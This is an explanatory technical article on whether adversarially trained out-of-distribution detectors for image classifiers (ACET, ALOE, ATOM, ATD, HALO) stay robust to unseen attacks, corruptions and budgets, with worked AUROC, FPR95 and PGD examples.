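# Whether adversarially trained out-of-distribution detectors stay robust to perturbations and outliers they were not trained on

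## What these detectors are trained against and how transfer is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the image shows something that is not on the list. For example, a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, will label a house number as "ship" or "frog", sometimes with high confidence. An OOD detector works alongside the classifier. It should accept in-distribution (ID) images, which come from the same distribution as the training data, and flag OOD images so that a person or a fallback procedure can handle them. Near-OOD images resemble the ID data but show different classes. The usual example for CIFAR-10 is CIFAR-100,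 whose hundred classes do not overlap with CIFAR-10's. Far-OOD images, such as handwritten digits, also differ in style or content.

Small deliberate changes to an image can fool an out-of-distribution detector. Since 2018, several research groups have trained detectors on images altered by an attack to make them more robust. They must choose in advance how large the alterations can be, what form they take and which images are altered, but a real attacker need not follow those choices. Transfer is the robustness that remains when the attack or the outliers differ from those used in training.

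### Score, threshold and attack

A detector reduces each image x to one number, the OOD score g(x), and flags the image when the score exceeds a threshold τ. The simplest score is one minus the largest class probability from the classifier's softmax, the final step that turns raw outputs into probabilities that sum to one. If a ten-class classifier gives "horse" a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.03. The score reaches its maximum of 0.9 when every class has a probability of 0.1.

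An attacker who can compute the gradient of g with respect to each pixel can push the score across τ without visibly changing the picture. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can move each value by about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction helps. In a linear approximation, this shifts the score by 0.031 times the sum of the absolute gradients. If the average absolute gradient is 0.01, the shift is 0.96, more than the whole range of the score. The estimate is rough because networks are not linear, but thousands of tiny changes can together reverse the detector's decision.

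An attack can reverse a detector's decision in either direction. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with a driving system. An OOD-side attack makes OOD images look ID, so the system accepts an altered picture of a mailbox and classifies it as a stop sign. An ID-side attack alters a real stop sign so that the system rejects it and fails to act. A two-sided attack combines the two.

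### AUROC and FPR95

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen ID image, so it does not depend on a threshold. A perfect detector reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose three OOD images have scores of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.45, and three ID images have scores of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.20. The OOD image has the higher score in eight of the nine OOD-ID pairs (all except 0.45 against 0.55), so AUROC is 8/9. If an OOD-side attack lowers each OOD score by 0.3, to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.15, the OOD image has the higher score in only five pairs, and AUROC falls to 5/9. If an ID-side attack also raises each ID score by 0.3, to 0.85, 0.65 and 0.50, the OOD image has the higher score in only one pair, 0.60 against 0.50, and AUROC falls to 1/9.

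A result of 1/9 is far worse than a coin toss because the attack has reversed most of the ranking. Inverting the detector's output would not help, because the inverted detector would misrank clean images and an attacker who knew of the inversion would push the scores the other way. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) reports an even lower result for a detector with no adversarial training, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. Its AUROC fell from 0.906 on clean images to 0.0001 under a two-sided attack at 8/255. The paper also repeats an earlier observation that attacking both sides effectively doubles the budget.

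FPR95 is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. The example has only three ID images, so the threshold must accept all of them. Before any attack, the threshold is 0.55 and the detector accepts one of the three OOD images. It accepts two after the OOD-side attack and all three after the two-sided attack. FPR95 is then at its maximum, but AUROC can still fall. Under attack on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues' softmax baseline and their outlier-exposed detector both had an FPR95 of almost 100%, but their AUROCs were 0.10 and 0.25.

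FPR95 also refers to two different quantities, so figures from papers that define it differently are not comparable. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) uses the definition just given. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) counts OOD images as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of the outliers.

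### Outlier exposure and its two adversarial versions

Outlier exposure is the technique that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in that paper. Besides the labelled ID images, the classifier sees a large auxiliary set of training outliers and learns to be undecided about them. The loss is

average over ID images of CE(f(x), y) + λ · average over training outliers of CE(f(x′), U)

where f(x) is the vector of class probabilities, y the true label, CE the cross-entropy and U the uniform distribution that gives each of K classes 1/K. The second term is smallest when the classifier spreads its output evenly, which is also where the softmax-based OOD score peaks. The weight λ was 0.5 in the image experiments. For CIFAR-10 the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images from which Hendrycks and colleagues had removed the CIFAR pictures. Average AUROC on test outliers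 from other datasets rose from 0.893 to 0.978.

They took this as evidence that the learned cues generalise to unseen outliers, and the evidence is good for clean images. For example, a house-number classifier exposed to natural photographs as outliers learned to flag emojis. But when they used noise-distorted images instead, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new kinds of outlier. Karunanayake and colleagues see the same weakness in the whole family of methods, which they say become tuned to particular kinds of outlier.

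None of this training involves an attack. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, added one with adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET). Its loss is one-sided:

average over ID images of CE(f(x), y) + λ · average over training outliers z of max over ‖u − z‖∞ ≤ ε of [ log of the largest class probability at u ]

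For each outlier z, the inner maximum is taken over all images u within ε of z, and training lowers the classifier's confidence on the image where it is highest. ACET does not perturb the ID images. The original version used smoothed noise as outliers and set ε to 0.3. Lyons Keenan and colleagues formulate ACET with real outlier images and replace the log-confidence with the cross-entropy to U.

With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Hein and colleagues attacked fresh noise images using the same perturbation budget as in training and five times as many attack steps. An ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 0.035. A classifier trained on unattacked noise had an AUROC of 0.032, although it separated unattacked noise perfectly. ACET reached 0.999, a strong result against the threat used in training, but this test involves almost no transfer. On unattacked real images, ACET raised AUROC from 0.850 to 0.981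 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) but barely changed it for CIFAR-100, from 0.856 to 0.852.

Chen and colleagues' method, ALOE, is two-sided. It attacks the ID images too:

average over ID images of max over δ of CE(f(x + δ), y) + λ · average over training outliers of max over δ of CE(f(x′ + δ), U)

with every perturbation δ inside the same L∞ budget. They compared it with partial versions on CIFAR-10, averaging over six test outlier sets and attacking both sides at 1/255. Plain outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.251. Attacking only the ID images in training, with no outliers at all, gave 0.667; adding clean outliers gave 0.784; attacking those outliers as well gave 0.913. On clean images ALOE lost almost nothing against outlier exposure (0.983 against 0.985), though 1/255 is a very small budget.

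### One step of PGD

The inner maximum has no exact solution for a neural network, so both methods approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random perturbation inside the budget and repeats one update. For an OOD-side attack it is

δ ← Π( δ − α · sign(∇g(x + δ)) )

and an ID-side attack has a plus in place of the minus. The gradient ∇g gives, for each colour value, the direction in which the OOD score rises. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full step α. The projection Π then returns to the allowed set whatever has left it.

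Suppose the budget is 8/255 and the step is 2/255. In units of 1/255, these are 8 and 2, and colour values run from 0 to 255. One colour value was 120 in the original image, and the attack has already raised it by 7. Raising it further would lower the OOD score, so the update adds 2. The total change of 9 exceeds the budget, so Π cuts it to 8, leaving the value at 128. A second value was originally 252, and the attack has raised it by 2, to 254. The update would take it to 256, above the maximum, so it stops at 255.

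PGD finds a damaging perturbation but does not prove that no worse one exists, so Karunanayake and colleagues treat AUROC under attack as an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC. More steps tighten the bound up to a point. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran a two-sided attack on HALO, their own two-sided method, average AUROC fell from 0.631 with 5 steps to 0.618 with 40, and hardly moved after that.

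### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states what the attacker may do, and for detectors it has four parts, each of which can differ between training and test. One part is the norm, which measures the size of a perturbation. L∞ is the largest change to any single value. L2 is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an attacker limited by it can change a few pixels a lot if the rest stay the same. RATIO combines ALOE's objective with L2, which allows a comparison of the two norms. ATOM, another outlier-trained detector, was also tested on ordinary image corruptions, which need not stay within a limit set by any norm.

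The budget ε is the largest perturbation allowed in the chosen norm. It varies a great deal between papers, even for a method of the same name:

| Training recipe | Training outliers | L∞ budget | Images attacked | PGD steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET, Hein and colleagues | smoothed noise | 0.3 (about 77/255) | outliers | 40 |
| ALOE, Chen and colleagues | 80 Million Tiny Images | 1/255 | ID and outliers | 2 |
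| ALOE, retrained by Lyons Keenan and colleagues | TIN597, an outlier set from the OpenOOD benchmark | 8/255 | ID and outliers | 10 |

Whether an attack perturbs ID or OOD inputs matters as much as its budget. Lyons Keenan and colleagues built a toy problem in the plane, with two ID classes and two outlier regions, for which a perfectly robust solution existed. A small network trained with attacks on the ID points resisted ID-side attacks but failed against OOD-side ones. Training with attacks on the outliers did the reverse. Only training with both kinds of attack gave robust boundaries for both classification and detection.

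The fourth part is the score under attack. An attack on the classifier is designed to cause a wrong label, not to move the OOD score. When Chen and colleagues ran a classifier attack at 1/255 on CIFAR-10 images, the outlier-exposed detector rejected only about 12% of them, compared with the 5% of clean images that its threshold rejects. A fair test therefore follows the gradient of the detector's own score. ALOE has a similar mismatch between training and testing. Its attack on ID images raises the classification loss in training but pushes the output towards uniform at test time, so the two can differ a little even when the norm, budget and side all match.

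An experimenter can change the OOD test dataset while holding the attack fixed, or the reverse. If both change at once, a drop in AUROC cannot be attributed to either one alone.

### Three yardsticks for transfer

An AUROC of 0.60 under an attack that the detector was not trained on can be good or bad, depending on what it is compared with.

One comparison is with an ordinarily trained detector under the same attack. Papers on robust detection often report only this comparison, but the baseline is easy to beat because the performance of ordinary detectors falls close to zero under modest attacks. ALOE's headline result, for example, is an increase in AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 from 0.343, for outlier exposure without adversarial training, to 0.927. Both detectors also used ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score. This comparison shows that adversarial training helped, but not how much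 robustness is lost when the threat changes.

Measuring transfer requires comparing a detector's performance under an unseen attack with its performance under the attack it was trained on. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), a study of classifiers, calls the training attack the "source" threat model and the test attack the "target", and aims to reduce the drop in performance between them. A small drop can be misleading, because a detector that already performs poorly under its training attack can't get much worse.

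The most demanding comparison is with a detector trained directly against the new threat. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) makes this comparison for classifiers with a score called Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR). UAR is the sum of a model's accuracies under an attack at six perturbation sizes, divided by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training against the same attack achieved at each size, multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means the model does as well overall as the best models trained against that attack.

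Their results on a 100-class subset of ImageNet show how much the three comparisons can differ. A model trained on L∞ attacks at 8/255 had an average UAR of 42.2 over six attacks it was not trained on, including simulated fog and elastic warping. That was three times the ordinary model's 14.0, but about half the trained model's own UAR of 82.6 against L∞ attacks. It was also 58 points below 100, the UAR that represents training directly on each attack. Training at 32/255 instead raised the L∞ score to 88.1 but cut the average over the unseen attacks to 31.8, which suggests that the extra robustness was specific to the training norm.

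The range of perturbation budgets tested can also make a detector look more robust than it is. In the same study, a model trained on L2 attacks seemed to resist small elastic distortions, but this apparent transfer disappeared at larger sizes. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, recommend testing a range from perturbations that barely reduce accuracy after adversarial training to ones that seriously reduce it or confuse people. Over such a range, they also found negative transfer, with training on stronger elastic attacks generally improving accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowering it against every other type they tried.

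All of these figures come from classifiers, and UAR would need adjusting to be used for detectors. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and an attack can lower that to zero, so a plain ratio of two AUROCs would give credit for guessing.

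## ATOM tested on image corruptions and on attacked in-distribution images

The best-known claim that adversarial outlier training generalises to unseen attacks comes from the group that developed ALOE. In *ATOM* (adversarial training with informative outlier mining), Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a detector against L∞ attacks on outliers and then tested it on blurred, foggy and otherwise corrupted images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, ATOM accepted far fewer corrupted OOD images than earlier detectors, although its training included no corruptions. Most of that gain seems to come from the choice of training outliers rather than the adversarial training. In later tests, ATOM also had almost no robustness when the attacker altered ID images.

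### An extra class and a search for hard outliers

Outlier exposure and ACET teach a K-class classifier to be undecided about outliers. ATOM instead adds a class K + 1 for outliers, and its OOD score is the probability that the network F gives to this class. The loss is

average over ID images of CE(F(x), y) + λ · average over selected outliers of max over ‖u − x′‖∞ ≤ ε of CE(F(u), K + 1)

with λ = 1. The inner maximum works as in ACET, except that the attack lowers the outlier probability. Training attacks half of the outliers in each batch and leaves the other half clean, along with all the ID images, so the threat model is OOD-side only. The paper's appendix gives the budget as 8/255 in L∞, with five PGD steps of 2/255 from a random start.

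The selection of outliers is the new part. Without it, the network soon gives most outliers a score close to 1, and further training on them changes little. Chen and colleagues saw this happen by epoch 30 of a 100-epoch run on CIFAR-10. Before each epoch, ATOM therefore does the following:

1. It draws N = 400,000 random images from 80 Million Tiny Images.
2. It computes the OOD score of each image, without any attack, and sorts the images from the lowest score to the highest.
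3. It skips the first qN images and keeps the next n = 100,000 for the epoch.

A low score marks a hard outlier, one that the current network comes close to classifying as ID. With q = 0, training uses the 100,000 hardest outliers. With q = 0.125, the CIFAR-10 setting, it skips the hardest 50,000 and uses the next 100,000. With q = 0.5, the CIFAR-100 setting, it skips the hardest 200,000 and uses the next 100,000.

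Skipping the hardest images makes sense because both CIFAR datasets are labelled subsets of Tiny Images. Some near-duplicates of CIFAR images remain in the pool even after exact matches are removed, and training the network to classify them as outliers would teach it to reject ID images. SVHN has no such overlap with the pool, and q = 0 worked best when it was the ID dataset.

### The theoretical case for mining

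Chen and colleagues support outlier mining with a proof in a simplified model. ID images are points from a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Nearly all such points lie about σ√d from μ, so a good detector accepts every point inside a ball and flags the rest. An L∞ perturbation of size ε moves a point by a straight-line distance of at most ε√d. Suppose almost all OOD points lie further from μ than σ√d + σγ + ε√d, where γ sets the margin. A detector using a ball around μ with radius σ√d + σγ then accepts nearly all ID points and still flags nearly all OOD points after an attack.

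The difficulty is estimating μ. With ID data alone, the number of examples needed grows as d/γ². Outliers that closely surround the ID data make this easier, because a badly placed ball will contain some of them and the training loss penalises that. With enough such outliers, the number of ID examples needed falls to the order of d/γ⁴. If γ = d^(1/8), that is d^(1/2) examples instead of d^(3/4), or about 55 instead of 413 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

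Distant outliers don't help, since they fall outside the ball wherever its centre is. ID examples in the outlier pool do harm, because they count against the correct centre. Mining removes most of both by keeping only the outliers whose distance from a provisional centre falls within a set interval. ATOM applies the same idea in practice by using a slice of the sorted list.

In general, the number of outliers needed for the guarantee grows as exp(Cγ⁴) for some constant C, and with γ = d^(1/8) the exponent grows as √d. Far fewer are needed if the useful outliers are spread evenly around the ID data, but this is unlikely in real image collections. The proof gives a reason to train on outliers near the boundary, but it covers only L∞ attacks on OOD points, so it doesn't support expecting robustness to fog or to attacks on ID images.

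### Six OOD datasets and 75 corrupted copies

For the main experiments, Chen and colleagues trained DenseNet networks with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID data. The six OOD test sets were SVHN, Textures, two collections of scene photographs (Places365 and iSUN) and two versions of a third scene collection, LSUN, one cropped and one shrunk to CIFAR size. The detectors faced each test set in four forms:

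- **Clean:** the original OOD images.
- **L∞:** a PGD attack at 8/255 with 40 steps of 1/255.
- **Corruption:** 15 types of noise, blur, weather effect and digital distortion at five severities each. This gives 75 copies of every image, and the attacker keeps the copy with the lowest OOD score.
- **Combined:** an L∞ attack that starts from the worst corrupted copy.

Like the training attack, the L∞ test perturbs out-of-distribution images, and it uses the same norm, perturbation limit and detection score. It therefore measures whether robustness to that attack holds on new images. The corruption and combined tests measure whether robustness transfers to a kind of perturbation not used in training.

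The table gives FPR95 in percent. All the detectors used Tiny Images as outliers, and Chen and colleagues retrained ACET with the same budget and number of steps as ATOM.

| ID data | Training | Clean | L∞ | Corruption | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 3.66 | 99.94 | 56.25 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 12.28 | 74.45 | 66.93 | 96.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM without mining | 2.65 | 44.31 | 42.28 | 65.17 |
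| CIFAR-10 | ATOM without adversarial training | 1.87 | 99.90 | 30.58 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 1.69 | 20.55 | 25.26 | 38.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 49.21 | 100.00 | 99.96 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 50.93 | 76.27 | 99.53 | 99.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM without mining | 51.50 | 70.33 | 99.70 | 99.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM without adversarial training | 36.94 | 99.97 | 98.17 | 100.00 |
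| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 32.30 | 38.72 | 93.15 | 93.44 |

On CIFAR-10, ATOM did nearly as well against corruptions as against the attack it was trained on, and it was the only method in the table to keep FPR95 below 50% under the combined attack. The differences are large, but each figure comes from a single training run.

On CIFAR-100, ATOM's robustness to attacks largely failed to transfer to corruptions. At the FPR95 threshold, it accepted 93.15% of OOD images after the worst corruption, compared with 38.72% after the L∞ attack. It still ranked many corrupted images correctly, with an AUROC of 0.720, well above outlier exposure's 0.450.

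Part of this result comes from the severity of the test, which takes the worst of 75 corrupted copies of each image. If each copy independently had a 3% chance of being accepted, the detector would accept at least one copy for about 90% of images. Copies of the same image are not independent, so this calculation overstates the effect, but FPR95 in this test can still be far higher than the share of corrupted images that the detector would accept on average.

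The choice of training outliers also mattered. When Chen and colleagues replaced Tiny Images with random crops of ImageNet photographs, ATOM's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell to 57.79% under corruption and 58.49% under the combined attack. Outlier exposure, which involves no attack, also improved under corruption, with its FPR95 falling from 99.96% to 86.83%.

A detector that is robust to two attacks separately can still fail when they are combined. With SVHN as the ID data and Tiny Images as the outliers, ATOM's FPR95 was 5.47% under corruption and 7.02% under the L∞ attack, but 96.33% under both together. This is probably because adversarial training protects a small neighbourhood around each training outlier, and a heavily corrupted image can lie outside all of them. With the ImageNet crops as outliers, ATOM's FPR95 under the combined attack was 7.30%, so the failure is not inherent to the method.

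Another limitation is that the test corrupts only the OOD images, whereas fog on a real road would also cover ID objects. A detector that flagged every foggy image would get a perfect score on this test but could not distinguish ID from OOD objects in fog.

### Mining explains most of the gain on corruptions

The two partial versions of ATOM in the table help separate the effects of adversarial training and mining. On CIFAR-10, removing adversarial training but keeping mining raised FPR95 from 20.55% to 99.90% under L∞ attack, but only from 25.26% to 30.58% under corruption. Removing mining but keeping adversarial training raised FPR95 under corruption by 17 points. Chen and colleagues describe the version without adversarial training as comparable to full ATOM on corruptions.

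Varying the sampling parameter q gives similar evidence, because it changes the choice of outliers but not the attack used in training. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 under corruption was 40.46% with q = 0, 22.71% with q = 0.25 and 41.02% with q = 0.75. A poor choice of outliers therefore removed nearly all the benefit, even with full adversarial training.

Comparing ACET with outlier exposure also tests whether L∞ training transfers to corruptions, because both use random outliers but only ACET attacks them. If the training transferred reliably, ACET should consistently have the lower FPR95. The appendix allows nine comparisons under corruption, across three ID datasets, two networks and two sets of training outliers. ACET's FPR95 was lower in six, two of them by less than half a point, and higher in three. On CIFAR-10 with Tiny Images, it was about 11 points worse than outlier exposure with a DenseNet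 and 20 points better with a WideResNet.

Self-supervised OOD feature learning (SOFL) also gives outliers their own classes, but it uses no adversarial training. It still did better than ATOM on corruptions when SVHN was the ID dataset, with an FPR95 of 3.78% against 5.47%, and it kept a small lead with the other network and with the other training outliers. ATOM was clearly better on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

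Adversarial training may still help. The experiments don't include a version of ATOM that has the extra class but no mining or attacks, so outlier exposure is used here as a rough substitute. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 is 56.25%, 14 points worse than the 42.28% of ATOM without mining, but the attacks and the extra class could each account for some of that difference. Adversarial training is clearly necessary against the combined attack, where mining alone left FPR95 at 99.99%.

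The corruptions were not wholly unseen either, because Chen and colleagues chose q using the average FPR95 on 10,000 held-out Tiny Images across all four forms of the test, including corruption. For CIFAR-10, they would have chosen the same q from the clean and L∞ results alone. For CIFAR-100, they would have chosen q = 0.25 instead of 0.5, which would have raised FPR95 under corruption on the real test sets from 93.15% to 97.71%.

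### Attacks on ID images

Chen and colleagues define robustness in terms of perturbed OOD inputs, and none of their tests attacks an ID image. Two later papers tested ATOM on attacked ID images and introduced detectors, ATD and HALO, that train on both perturbed ID and perturbed OOD images. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, used PGD with 100 steps at 8/255. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, ATOM's AUROC fell from 0.983 on clean images to 0.156 when they attacked only ID images and 0.067 when they attacked both ID and OOD images. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.925 to 0.089 and 0.085, respectively.

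Lyons Keenan and colleagues retrained ATOM on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at the same budget. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, its AUROC under an ID-side attack was 0.033. The average over all six OOD datasets was 0.095, compared with 0.030 for outlier exposure. On TinyImageNet, a set of small everyday photographs, ATOM did slightly worse than outlier exposure. Compared with an ordinarily trained detector, which is the weakest of the three yardsticks, ATOM's robustness to OOD-side attacks hardly transferred to ID-side attacks.

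A two-dimensional toy problem from Lyons Keenan and colleagues shows how this can happen. One ID class occupies a square with horizontal positions from 0 to 3, and the nearest outlier square runs from −7 to −4. The attacker can move any point by 1.5 in each coordinate. If the detector's boundary is a vertical line between −4 and 0, it must lie to the right of −2.5 to be robust on the OOD side, because an attack can move an outlier from −4 to −2.5. To be robust on the ID side, it must lie to the left of −1.5, because an attack can move an ID point from 0 to −1.5.

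Only a boundary between −2.5 and −1.5 satisfies both conditions. Training that attacks only the outliers permits any boundary between −2.5 and 0. With a boundary at −1, for example, the detector flags every attacked outlier, but it also flags an ID point that an attack has moved from 0 to −1.5. Training that attacks only the ID points permits any boundary between −4 and −1.5, so the detector can miss attacked outliers.

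Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained a small network on a similar two-dimensional problem. When they attacked only the outliers during training, the boundary moved closer to the ID points wherever outliers were nearby, which slightly improved robustness on the OOD side but could reduce it on the ID side. When they attacked both ID points and outliers, the margin around the ID points grew mainly in directions without outliers, so the two kinds of robustness may conflict where the distributions are close together. ATOM's outlier mining could make this problem worse because it selects outliers near the ID data, but neither re-test isolates the effect of mining.

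On real images, however, robustness does not transfer equally well in both directions. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested TRADES, an adversarial training method for classifiers that attacks only ID images and uses no outliers. Its average AUROC was 0.720 on clean images, 0.576 under ID-side attacks and 0.605 under OOD-side attacks, so its robustness transferred to attacks on OOD images, which it had never trained on. Under OOD-side attacks, TRADES scored higher than ATOM on four of the six datasets, but ATOM had the higher average (0.646) because it did much better on Textures and handwritten digits.

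A possible explanation is that ID-side training makes the network's output change slowly around natural photographs, including those of unfamiliar classes. ATOM's loss does not limit how fast the output changes around ID images. An advantage of leaving those images clean is that ATOM classified 95.20% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 94.39% for an ordinary network.

### Weaker OOD-side results in the re-tests

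Both re-tests also attacked OOD images at 8/255, as Chen and colleagues had done, and ATOM did much worse than in the original paper.

| | Chen and colleagues | Azizmalayeri and colleagues | Lyons Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC, CIFAR-10 as ID data | 0.889 | 0.447 | 0.646 |
| PGD steps | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Step size | 1/255 | 0.2/255 | 0.5/255 |
| OOD test sets | SVHN, Textures, Places365, iSUN, two versions of LSUN | MNIST, TinyImageNet, Places365, LSUN, iSUN, Birds, Flowers, COIL-100 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |

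Differences in the test sets explain part of the gap. The original paper's six test sets include no near-OOD set such as CIFAR-100, on which ATOM's AUROC was only 0.498 in the 2025 re-test. But scores also fell on datasets that both used, from 0.978 to 0.592 on Places365 and from 0.965 to 0.768 on Textures.

Chen and colleagues attacked ATOM again with 100 steps and five random restarts, and its average AUROC fell from 0.889 to 0.838, so their 40-step attack had overstated its robustness. But 0.838 is still far above 0.447, and a stronger attack does not seem to be enough to explain the rest of the gap.

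The remaining possible explanation is a difference in training. Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran ATOM's public code in a common set-up, with a ResNet-18 network and TIN597 as the outliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues name Food-101, a set of food photographs, as their training outliers, but they also say that they trained earlier methods by the original guidelines, so their ATOM may still have used Tiny Images. Their CIFAR-100 results also suggest that the trained network explains the difference. ATOM's AUROC under the OOD-side attack was higher on CIFAR-100, at 0.728, than on CIFAR-10, although the attack and the OOD test sets were the same. In the original paper the two figures were almost equal, at 0.880 and 0.889.

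Even in the original tests, small changes in the data had large effects. ATOM's AUROC under the L∞ attack was 0.995 on the cropped version of LSUN and 0.718 on the shrunken version, although both come from the same photographs. Comparisons between attacks on OOD images and attacks on in-distribution images are therefore safer when both figures come from the same paper. In the 2022 re-test, ATOM's AUROC falls from 0.447 when OOD images are attacked to 0.156 when in-distribution images are attacked. In the 2025 re-test, it falls from 0.646 to 0.095.

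## HALO and ATD tested at perturbation sizes other than the one trained on

ATD and HALO train against attacks on both ID and OOD images, so they lack ATOM's weakness to attacks on ID images. But they train at a single budget, 8/255 in L∞, and an attacker can use a larger one. The published tests provide little evidence about robustness to larger budgets. ATD's results cover only its training budget and half that budget. HALO was tested over a range of budgets, but the results are reported mainly as a ranking against other methods. Both detectors also rely on a technique designed to limit how far robustness extends past the training budget.

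### ATD: a discriminator on robust features

In ATD, short for adversarially trained discriminator, a discriminator network outputs a single number D, the probability that an input is ID, and the OOD score is 1 − D. Azizmalayeri and colleagues borrowed the design from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces fake examples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. They argue that real training outliers rarely resemble the OOD images a detector will be given, and that a good generator would cover a wider range.

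ATD's training has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on ID images with HAT, a form of adversarial training explained below, and remove its last layer. The remaining network h turns an image into a list of features that small perturbations change relatively little.
2. Train a generator G to turn random noise z into fake features. This is an easier task than generating whole images.
3. Attack each ID image to lower D and each real training outlier to raise it, using gradients through both h and D. The generated features need no attack, because G already learns to fool the discriminator.
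4. Update D to increase the objective below and G to decrease it, leaving h unchanged.

average over ID images of log( min over δ of D(h(x + δ)) )
+ α · average over training outliers of log( 1 − max over δ of D(h(x′ + δ)) )
+ (1 − α) · average over noise z of log( 1 − D(G(z)) )

With α = 0.5, real and generated outliers have equal weight.

Most of ATD's robustness comes from its feature extractor. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, ATD's AUROC under a two-sided attack at 8/255 was 0.693. Training the discriminator without attacks lowered it to 0.511, and replacing the robust extractor with an ordinarily trained network lowered it to 0.029.

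According to Lyons Keenan and colleagues, ATD's extractor had also learned from extra images that its competitors lacked, taken from 80 Million Tiny Images and labelled by a classifier. When they retrained ATD without these images, its average two-sided AUROC was 0.489, against HALO's 0.618. When both methods had the extra images and a longer training run, ATD averaged 0.591 and HALO 0.608. Much of HALO's lead over ATD therefore depends on the data available.

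### HALO: TRADES extended to outliers

HALO uses one classifier for both tasks. Its OOD score is a form of entropy, which is highest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes. The loss for an ID image x with label y has three terms:

CE(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) ) + γ · CE( f(x̃), ỹ )

The loss for a training outlier x′ has two:

KL( f(x′), U ) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x′), f(x′ + δ) )

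The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The total loss is the ID average plus η times the outlier average, with β = 3, γ = 0.5 and η = 2 by default.

The first two ID terms come from TRADES. One rewards the right answer on the clean image, and the other penalises any change in the output under attack. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 after the attack. The clean term is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. The KL term is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.23, which becomes 0.68 when multiplied by β. ALOE has only one term for this image, −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Changing β therefore adjusts HALO's balance between clean performance and robustness, and ALOE's loss has no equivalent weight.

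The third ID term comes from HAT, short for helper-based adversarial training. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training pushes a classifier's decision boundary unnecessarily far from the data in some directions, which costs accuracy. HAT pulls it back with an additional "helper" example for each ID image:

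1. PGD finds the perturbation δ, within 8/255, that most changes the output of the classifier in training.
2. Doubling δ gives the helper image x̃ = x + 2δ, in which a colour value can differ from the original by up to 16/255.
3. A separate, ordinarily trained classifier labels the image x + δ. Its answer, often wrong, becomes the helper label ỹ.

The KL term trains the classifier to keep its output steady for perturbations up to 8/255. At 16/255, the helper term trains it to predict a different class if the ordinary classifier mislabels the attacked input, and the correct class otherwise.

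The helper term improves HALO's detection at the perturbation size used in training. In an ablation on CIFAR-10 with three runs per version, HALO averaged a clean AUROC of 0.920 and a two-sided AUROC of 0.604, compared with 0.902 and 0.588 without the helper term. Lyons Keenan and colleagues set β to 6 in the version without the term so that both versions classified about the same share of attacked ID images correctly.

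### How a larger budget uses up the score gap

A detector can work at one perturbation budget and fail at a larger one because the larger budget lets an attacker shift its scores further. Suppose a detector gives OOD images an average score 0.6 higher than ID images, and each 1/255 of budget lets an attacker move a score by 0.02. At 8/255, a two-sided attack lowers the OOD scores by 0.16 and raises the ID scores by 0.16, which leaves a gap of 0.28. At 16/255, each shift is 0.32, so ID images score 0.04 higher on average than OOD images.

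A second detector with a smaller gap can overtake the first as the attack gets stronger if its score shifts less. The table adds a steady detector with a clean gap of 0.5 and a score shift of 0.0125 per 1/255.

| Invented example | Clean gap | One-sided, 8/255 | Two-sided, 8/255 | Two-sided, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-gap detector | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Steady detector | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

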